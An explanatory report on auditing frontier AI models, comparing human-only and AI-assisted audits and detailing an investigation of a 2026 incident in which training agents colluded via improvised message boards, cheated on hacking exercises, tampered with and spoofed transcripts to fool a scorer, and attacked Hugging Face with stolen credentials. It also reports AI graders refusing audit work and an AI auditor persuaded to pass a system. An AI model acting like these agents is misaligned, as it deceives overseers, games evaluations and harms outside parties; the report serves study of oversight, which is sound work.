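# AI assistance in safety audits of frontier models: assurance, cost and verification capacity

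## What a frontier audit checks and where AI can help

In a frontier AI audit, people outside an AI company systematically check its safety claims, or check its systems and practices against a standard. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The audit resembles a financial audit, in which an outside accountant reads books that the public never sees and publishes an opinion on them. Frontier auditors examine private material, such as unreleased models, training records and internal decisions, and report on whether the company's account of its risks is accurate. There is far more of this material than they can read, so many auditors now use AI systems to help. Whether that makes their conclusions more or less reliable is an open question.

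### How an audit differs from an evaluation

People often use "audit" for any outside test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at auditing groups, universities and think tanks, defines the terms more precisely. An evaluation measures a property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as how often the model produces working code for a cyberattack. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. An audit uses both to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a serious problem is absent or that the auditors would have found it. Independence also matters. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests calling a product team's check of its own product an evaluation or an assurance exercise rather than an audit.

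An accurate evaluation can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means treating one part as if it stood for the whole. A developer runs many models at once, and tests on the public flagship reveal little about an internal version with wider permissions. A model that behaves well in a chat window may behave badly once other software lets it use tools for hours. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. If thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), they can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

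The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three jobs that developers give to outsiders. Some outsiders confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from them. Some investigate the same question with their own methods. Others supply expertise or extra labor, which can be useful but is not an audit in the sense used here.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did the confirming kind of work at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To form that view,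 METR used a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data.

### Who does the work, and from what evidence

Government institutes, academics and a small group of specialist organisations do most outside testing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 of their reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings. Most of the reports are evaluations, not audits. Problems that outside testers find may not get fixed. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the survey's criteria for significant risk, the researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record, though companies may have acted without announcing it.

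Deeper arrangements are only a few months old. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord promising to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in strict qualifications, but she is right about the gap. Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

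OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms at length. Apollo Research is to check whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

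The evidence for an audit comes in several forms:

- Tests of the model, either through the interface that customers use or with deeper access to its internals.
- Transcripts. A transcript is the record of one AI agent's run, with its actions and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning.
- Documents, such as incident reports, release checklists, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).
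- Interviews with staff, which show how people really make decisions.
- Security checks and records of computing use, which bear on theft of the model and on training runs that nobody disclosed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Auditors at higher levels see more, take longer, and accept less on the company's word.

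| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
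| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; parts of the training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The internals of all models; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
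| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought the two higher levels possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

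The access granted in the new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI looks most like AAL-2, though each arrangement covers a narrower question than a full company audit would.

The table also gives a first idea of where AI might help. At AAL-2, auditors read a sample and assume that the rest resembles it. If AI helps them read faster, they can read more and assume less. But faster reading won't reveal a training run that left no trace in the files they received. To find one, they need records of computing use or an employee willing to talk.

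### One audit, step by step

Apollo, for example, will assess four claims in its work at OpenAI, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that strong tests do not elicit subversion. The sketch below shows how any audit team might check such claims and where AI can help.

1. The auditors and the developer first agree on the claims, the standard of evidence, the access and the rules for publication. This is negotiation, and people do it.

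2. The team then invents test scenarios. It needs situations in which a model would have both an opportunity and some reason to act against its developer, for instance a simulated office where the model holds an administrator's password and learns that a replacement is coming. A convincing scenario can take a person hours to write. A language model can turn one idea into hundreds of variants.

3. Someone has to converse with the target model, playing the user, the colleagues and the software tools, often over many turns. An AI system can play all these parts. Realism is a difficulty whoever does it. Transluce varied the identity of the person talking to a model while keeping the task the same, as Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026. The effects were small on average, but models that believed they were talking to AI lab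 employees tended to answer more cautiously.

4. The team reads transcripts, both from its own tests and from real use inside the company. Here AI can summarise each record, or pick out the passages that a person should look at.

5. Next comes grading. Did the model sabotage the task, or did it misunderstand an instruction? An AI grader can apply written criteria to every transcript, and it can err in two directions, by flagging harmless cases and by passing harmful ones.

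6. The auditors search documents for anything that supports or contradicts what they have found so far, such as an incident report that describes the same behaviour. AI can search by meaning and not only by keyword. Brundage and colleagues mention a further use, in which an AI system summarises material too sensitive to hand over. The auditor then depends on the summary without seeing the original.

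7. Interviews remain a job for people. At OpenAI they come with a restriction: Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That sends the team back to the documents.

8. Finally the team drafts its findings, gives the developer a chance to correct factual errors, and publishes. AI can write the draft and check each sentence against the evidence. A person still has to answer for the conclusion.

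AI assistance here excludes the ordinary software and statistics that auditors already use. A script that sends 10,000 fixed questions to a model and counts the correct answers follows rules that a person wrote and another person can inspect. The same is true of keyword searches, random sampling, margins of error, and the statistical signatures that auditors can use to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. An AI system, as the term is used here, makes judgements that nobody has written rules for, such as whether a paragraph of reasoning sounds deceptive. Auditors can re-run it but can't see why it made a given decision, so they have to test its judgement against their own.

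### Three ways to divide the work

In a human-only audit, no AI system produces tests, reads evidence or drafts findings. The auditors may use any ordinary software.

In supervised AI assistance, AI systems do part of the work while people direct it, check samples of it and take responsibility for the conclusions. For example, a language model might rank 50,000 transcripts by how suspicious they look. The audit team would then read the top few hundred, plus some from the bottom to see what the ranking missed.

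The remaining arrangement relies mostly on auditing agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out audit steps on another model with little human direction. People set the task and receive the report, while the agent forms a hypothesis, designs a test, reads the result and decides what to try next.

AI assistance and AI agents differ mainly in who decides where to look next. In practice the distinction is blurred, and the same team may use both in one week. A person who reads only what an agent selected has less control than the word "supervised" implies.

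Two measures help to compare the three. The first is verification capacity, the amount of evidence that an audit team can check to a stated standard in the time it has. Apollo's team at OpenAI will consist of six people for four months, or roughly 4,000 working hours. As an illustration, if a team of this size spent half its hours on transcripts, at thirty minutes each, it would read about 4,000. If the model misbehaved in one transcript out of every 10,000 and the team sampled at random, it would have a one-in-three chance of reading at least one case (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Reading ten times as many transcripts would raise the chance to 98%. The standard matters as much as the quantity, because extra reading helps little if the reader fails to recognise a case of misbehaviour.

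Cost per unit of assurance is an audit's cost divided by how much it reduces the chance of an undetected serious problem. An audit that costs twice as much is better value if it reduces that chance by more than twice as much. A very cheap audit that catches almost nothing has a high cost per unit of assurance.

### Why capacity is short

Few people can audit frontier models. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that safety-minded lawmakers and researchers increasingly agree on using independent auditors, but that advocates themselves warn too few people have the skills. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told her. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further, because many people who understand frontier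 models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders in the audited company from leading an audit but let them take other roles if they disclose their holdings. They worry that a complete ban would leave too few auditors.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that any role without one goes unchecked. AI might cover some of those gaps, but the team would then have nobody qualified to notice the AI's mistakes in those areas.

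Funding for evaluation is growing faster than the supply of auditors. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Irwin writes that training new auditors may still take longer than many supporters of the idea realise.

The amount of audit work is also growing. AP (2026) reported in November, citing an independent group's analysis, that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as quickly as it did a year ago. Each new model or changed safeguard can make an earlier conclusion outdated, sometimes within days or weeks. Lawmakers also want more frequent checks. Illinois passed an audit law in July, and a Massachusetts bill that was still before the legislature in mid-November would require yearly compliance audits plus independent evaluations of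 catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Apollo's pilot needs six people for four months to examine four claims about one type of risk. At that rate, a developer under the Massachusetts rule would need a team of similar size more or less permanently, and several such teams if the evaluations covered biological and cyber risks in the same depth.

The records have also grown. A chatbot's answer may run to a page, but an agent that works for hours leaves a long trail of commands, results and reasoning, and companies now run agents in large groups. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved about 1,200 agents. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can rarely help and verification usually falls to the small team with access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),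 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so nobody outside the two organisations can recheck it.

Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. AI search weakens the first claim, because a million documents are no longer too many to read. Even so, a language model can find the memo in which a manager approved an exception to the safety rules, but somebody still has to ask the manager why.

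## The case for audits done by people alone

If an auditor's most useful work is questioning managers, an audit team could perhaps do without AI entirely. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this. None of the writers who give the best reasons for distrusting AI in audits calls for a ban, and several want better AI tools.

In the press, *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) comes closest to arguing for audits done by people alone. Albergotti was writing about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents. He calls AI monitoring a fallback that falls short today, but he proposes heavy investment in better tools, possibly with government support. The most detailed technical reasons are in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security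 Institute. They discuss AI agents that research how to make later AI systems safe, which, like an audit, ends in a judgement about risk. They want developers to train agents that do this research reliably. In financial auditing, Ahmed, an audit manager at Armstrong Watson, insists that judgement must stay with the audit team but recommends controlled use of AI.

Anyone who wants the full case therefore has to assemble it from these parts. It comes in three strengths:

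- No AI from the audited developer. Auditors may still use other models.
- No AI in judgements. AI may search files or invent test scenarios, but people read the evidence behind each finding, grade it and draw the conclusions.
- No AI anywhere. This is the human-only audit.

### What people find out by asking

Chiodo's view that auditors primarily need access to people is easiest to defend for risks that lie in the company rather than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model runs, and how the company responds when a model behaves worryingly. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions. An engineer might tell the auditor, for example, that nobody reviews alerts on weekends, even though company policy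 states that engineers review every one.

In the Hugging Face case, investigators learned about the models' history by interviewing staff. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom said that the models involved had tended to improvise unauthorised message boards since at least May. Virtually all the transcripts that METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so more reading would not have revealed this. One researcher also said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the models took assignments from each other.

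People can also notice when evidence is missing. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then shared 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. A tool that only summarised the files it received would have worked from the first set. But Ahmed thinks AI can also help auditors spot missing information in contracts and board minutes, though it may drop a key clause from a summary.

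Judging an organisation's incentives is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from its embedded evaluators' reports, but may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." To judge a redaction, an auditor needs to know who asked for it and how publication would harm them, and files rarely contain those facts.

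Chiodo himself describes a drawback of the access he asks for. Auditors with a badge and a desk go to the Friday drinks, and the staff "become almost your friends." Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." An AI tool does not form such friendships, but it may still give way to persuasion. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation in which an AI auditor sometimes changed its verdict to "compliant" after the AI agent under audit argued that follow-up testing could deal with an unresolved weakness.

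Interviews are a good reason to pay for skilled people, but they don't settle who should read the files.

### Who makes the tool

Almost everyone accepts that an auditor must not depend on the company under audit. The independence argument is that an auditor who reads the evidence through that company's model depends on the company for what she sees, and so should not use the model.

The first premise has some legal force. Illinois's new law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own rules, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes their condition that the company must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.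 This condition doesn't cover the evaluator's software, but extending it to software would be a small change.

METR's investigation illustrates this dependence. The team analysed the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use for free, raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) per minute, and lifted safety filters that had interfered with the work. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, but a less willing company could have slowed the work badly without refusing a request.

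A supplier can also obstruct an audit without meaning to. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tried to test Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as graders of agents' logs, but both models refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals.

The main reply is that people have ties to developers too, so keeping AI out of an audit would not remove conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer during the evaluation, which misses recent jobs and pending offers. In the assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Evaluators also want companies to invite them back. METR writes that it was conscious that it might discourage developers from bringing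 in outside investigators, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, traces the conflict to the developer's freedom to pick its auditor.

Using a rival developer's model can also create a conflict of interest, because the rival may gain from a bad result. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Human auditors can have conflicts of interest too, but that is a poor reason to add another, so the argument against using the audited developer's own model still holds.

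A separate worry is that an AI tool may share the fault it is meant to find. If training has taught a family of models to treat some form of cheating as acceptable, a model from that family may not flag it in a transcript. Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared weights, training processes and data make the errors of AI agents more correlated than those of people. If two auditors each miss 20% of serious problems and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same problems, the figure stays at 20%. The Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society, at George Mason University, raises the same concern about any two models that learn from similar data, whoever makes them.

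AI agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the file name and change its behavior.

But human researchers also share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues say. And a tool with a blind spot does harm only if having it leads people to read less, or less carefully. If a team adds the tool and works just as hard as before, the tool can add findings and false alarms but can't take findings away. The dispute is then about how auditors behave once they have the tool. Hall and Thompson treat it as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

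### Who can check the result

If an AI system reaches its findings by steps that people can't follow, nobody can check those findings, so they give no assurance, no matter how often they are right.

The audit team may be the last people who can catch a mistake, because outsiders cannot. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for example, disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or reproduced these events.

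Bowkis and colleagues explain which AI mistakes human reviewers would miss. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is combining many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of risk, where the pieces often rest on the same assumptions but people count them as if they were independent. Because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people are least likely to notice.

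Two replies to this case seem strong. First, human judgement on these tasks is flawed whoever writes the first draft, so giving the tasks back to people removes only the errors that AI adds. Second, people can easily check much of the work in an audit. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. The same reasoning applies when an AI reader points to the line in a transcript where an agent deleted a log, because a person can check that line.

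An AI reader's finding is much harder to check when it is that 1,300 transcripts contain nothing suspicious. There is no specific line to look at, so the only full check is to read all the transcripts again. A favourable audit opinion consists largely of such findings, so the case for audits done by people alone is strongest where an audit is supposed to provide reassurance.

### Who answers for it, and who will be able to

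"Accountability can't be automated," Patrizia Bertini, managing partner at Euler Associates, told Reworked, a trade publication. Ahmed says audit tools take no responsibility for a conclusion. The argument is that somebody must answer for an audit's conclusion, and only a person or an organisation can. Nobody can properly answer for evidence they haven't seen so, it holds, people must see the evidence themselves.

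If the person who signs an audit must have seen the evidence, the case against using AI depends on how much of the evidence the rule covers. A partner who signs the audit of a large bank hasn't read every document and relies on junior staff. She can question them, however, and they can lose their jobs, which gives them a reason to be careful that an AI system lacks. A reasonable rule would require the signer to have seen the source behind every finding, which is possible even if auditors use AI to locate the sources. If the rule covers the whole record, human-only teams fail it too, because they also sign opinions about material that none of them has read.

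Diakopoulos adds that audits don't guarantee accountability. They produce information that other people, such as regulators and citizen groups, have to understand and act on. On that view, an audit that uncovers more may improve accountability more than one whose authors read every page they cite.

The concern about skill is longer-term. Auditors need practice judging transcripts to tell when an AI reader has misjudged one, and delegation takes that practice away. After some years, the people who formally supervise the tool may no longer be able to do so. Ahmed fears that auditors will gradually stop challenging outputs that look credible. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which researchers no longer do the research but can approve or decline it, like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Neither source measures a loss of skill. It is plausible that auditors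 who challenge outputs less will become less able to judge them, but this is an inference.

Audit teams could set aside some transcripts for people to read before they see any AI opinion. Few people can audit frontier models, so newcomers would need that practice anyway. A complete ban on AI assistance would also weaken audits in another way, because developers use AI to monitor their models, and auditors who have never worked with such tools would struggle to judge whether the monitoring works.

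### Where the secrets go

Much audit evidence is confidential, and each extra system that holds it is another place it can leak from. An AI tool is one such system, often running on another company's computers, so auditors should keep the evidence out of it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to protect test questions that the developer hasn't seen. An auditor who drafts such questions with the developer's model, on the developer's computers, may be revealing them to the developer.

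The need for confidentiality conflicts with the argument for independence. When METR analysed OpenAI's transcripts with an OpenAI model, no other AI company gained access to them. A rival's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to trust the rival with records of its research models. Auditors could avoid this conflict by running a model on machines inside the secure site. For financial audits, Ahmed proposes a more modest measure, which is that firms should approve particular tools and specify what information staff may enter.

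### How far the arguments reach

| Reason for exclusion | Version it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No AI from the audited developer | Models whose makers have no stake in the result |
| Shared faults | No AI from the audited developer; less strongly, no AI in judgements | AI as an extra reader beside people |
| Findings that nobody can check | No AI in judgements | Searches that lead a person to a passage |
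| Accountability | No AI in judgements | Searches and drafts, if the person who signs checks the sources |
| Loss of skill | No AI in a fixed share of judgements | AI for the rest |
| Confidentiality | No AI anywhere, if the auditors have no secure system | Models that run inside the secure site |

Only the confidentiality argument supports a complete ban on AI, and only under a condition that auditors can often change. A general case for banning AI throughout an audit needs the further premise that limited use won't stay limited. Bowkis and colleagues provide some support for this premise. They observe that tasks that seem clear-cut contain many judgement calls. An agent that runs automated tests chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret the result and how to present it. Similarly, a tool that only ranks transcripts in effect determines which ones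 nobody will read. If search involves judgement in this way, a rule that allows AI to search but not to judge is hard to enforce, while a complete ban is at least easy to state.

This is probably the best argument for the strictest version. But auditors can measure the size of the error by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the tool ranked low, while a ban avoids the error by giving up all the extra coverage.

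### The unread record

Albergotti estimates that the Hugging Face transcripts contain roughly as much text as 10,000 typical novels. At six hours a novel, one complete reading would take 60,000 hours. METR's three investigators had six days on site, enough to read about 24 novels' worth of text between them if they had read for eight hours a day and done nothing else. Apollo's planned team at OpenAI would have about 4,000 working hours, enough to read less than 7% of the transcripts.

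Human-only teams can use keyword searches to choose which transcripts to read instead of reading at random. OpenAI found the 1,196 transcripts for METR's last visit with a simple text search for the message board's location. But that search worked because the investigators already knew about the board, and it would not have found a conspiracy conducted somewhere they didn't know about.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed, and people could read such samples unaided. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that it is enough for people to evaluate random interactions: "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." Hall and Thompson think models will inevitably have to oversee other models.

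METR's team believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI agents made. It also says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. For people alone to read the whole record once would take about thirty of them a year, and they would all need the skill to recognise what they were reading.

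## The case for AI assistance under human supervision

Few audit teams could find thirty such readers, or ask a company to wait a year for them. Supporters of supervised AI assistance would therefore have AI systems go through all the records, while people set the questions, check samples and take responsibility for the findings.

Supporters of AI assistance mainly argue that keeping AI out lowers assurance, because auditors can hardly find a serious problem in records that nobody has read. For example, suppose that a single transcript contains the only sign of a serious problem. If people read a random 1% of the transcripts and would recognise the problem nine times out of ten, they have a 0.9% chance of finding it. If an AI system instead reads every transcript and flags the right one half the time, and people confirm four out of five correct flags, the chance rises to 40%, even though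 the AI is much worse than a person at recognising the problem.

The result reverses when the record is short enough for people to read in full, because they then find the problem 90% of the time and would do worse by relying on the AI's flags. The calculation also assumes that the AI's misses are random. A model that shares the fault under investigation, or is trying to hide it, may miss exactly the transcripts that matter, and the auditors would then vouch for a record they had in effect not examined. The claim therefore holds only if the record is far too long for people to read and the AI's mistakes are mostly random. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in offers good evidence on the first condition but much less on the second.

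### The incident and the seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in late July and August 2026, and published their account on 26 August.

ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises for AI agents. In each exercise, the agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw can't be exploited in 30–40% of the target programs, which they had not planned. Agents given an impossible exercise often began looking for ways to cheat.

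OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from one internal store and found they could leave each other messages there by creating folders with long names. Within four hours, according to METR, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. They then concluded that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but much of what the agents did next was meant to fool it. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from material on Hugging Face, and roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack there.

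On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how far they worked together, and whether the exercises themselves contributed. People set the questions, as the case for supervised assistance requires, although some of them worked for the company under investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh question and chose the dates.

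Some of these questions can be answered with a few good examples, but others require checking the whole record. For instance, auditors can conclude that no agent tried to warn a human only if a person or an AI has checked every agent.

### Sixty-five years of reading

The team's evidence included a copy of about 1.2 million message board entries, most of them file fragments, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. METR describes most transcripts as very long, "often many millions of tokens", but OpenAI redacted some figures on their size.

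Any estimate of the reading time therefore depends on assumptions. If the average transcript has 2 million tokens and a person reads 250 words (about 333 tokens) a minute, one transcript takes 100 hours and all 1,300 take about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years of 2,000 hours each. This is about twice the estimate implied by Albergotti's comparison with 10,000 novels, mostly because of the assumed transcript length. At 1 million tokens each, the total would be 65,000 hours. Skimming the 2-million-token transcripts at three times normal speed would still take one person nearly 22 working years.

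The team's processing limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If an AI system used the full limit and read each token once, it would process 2.6 billion tokens in 65 minutes at the first rate and six and a half minutes at the last. The actual work, which used up the $400,000 of model access, took much longer because agents reread passages and wrote reports on them.

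### How the team used AI agents

The investigators based most of their analysis on what they call classifier sweeps. For each sweep, they described a type of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. GPT-5.6 Sol then read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, if any, explained what was happening, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

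A separate analysis agent then read the entries with the highest ratings and a random selection of the rest. When it needed more context, it went back to the transcript or had a sub-agent read the whole transcript and answer questions about it. It then wrote a report with its conclusions and the most notable examples. Some of these agents managed many sub-agents, which had sub-agents of their own. The investigators read reports, looked up selected passages and decided what to ask next.

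They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. One produced the estimate that 700 agents had joined the attack. Another looked for agents that considered warning a human. It returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents gave the warning. A third found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had "spoofed" a command, meaning the transcript showed a false result. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

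The sweep for spoofing shows what supervision can add. An earlier sweep for deception in general had missed spoofing. The investigators found it while following up that sweep's results, and only then searched for it by name. The AI could read everything, but it found spoofing reliably only after people knew what to ask for. Even the dedicated sweep missed some cases, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

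One of the team's two numerical checks tested whether it had all the evidence. On the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, and it drew 100 random messages from the board to see whether an analysis agent could find who had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the writers of six. It then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back to examine a much fuller set.

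With that set, the team traced another 100 random messages. An analysis agent found the exact command behind 93 of them and a likely or certain author for six more, leaving one unexplained. METR infers that the agents in its transcripts account for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of that activity because many have gaps.

The other check covered the times of the agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record these, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. The half that were clock readings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates for the half that fell between readings were accurate to within a few minutes. In a larger automatic test, the median error was about 12 seconds, though the worst estimate was off by nine hours.

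These checks are careful, and the first one changed the investigation. It also partly answers the argument that noticing missing evidence is a job for people. People thought to ask whether the set was complete, but the proof came from an AI agent's search of long transcripts for 100 short messages. However, both checks tested whether the team had the right records in the right order, not how often GPT-5.6 Sol misunderstood what it read. The investigators relied on spot checks for that.

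### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the mistakes that METR reports were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier that sorted messages by topic could not reliably tell attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the team merged the two categories.

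Results also depended heavily on how the question was asked. The final sweep found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of cheating. Neither figure is wrong, but each alone would give a different impression of the agents.

A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, labeled to look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up never plainly said that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved the change.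 METR saw no evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose. It worries that its anecdotes may be too charitable about the attacking agents' motives and may make their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not put the most important findings near the top. At 500 words a page, three people could divide a thousand pages between them and finish in about 11 hours each. Checking the claims takes much longer, because any claim may come from a transcript that takes 100 hours to read and makes little sense in extracts. The investigators say they had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of their twelve full sweeps. One of these covered how agents evaded security checks, and for that topic they used examples from an earlier, smaller sweep. The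 argument about unread evidence applies to AI reports too, since an unread report gives no more assurance than an unread transcript.

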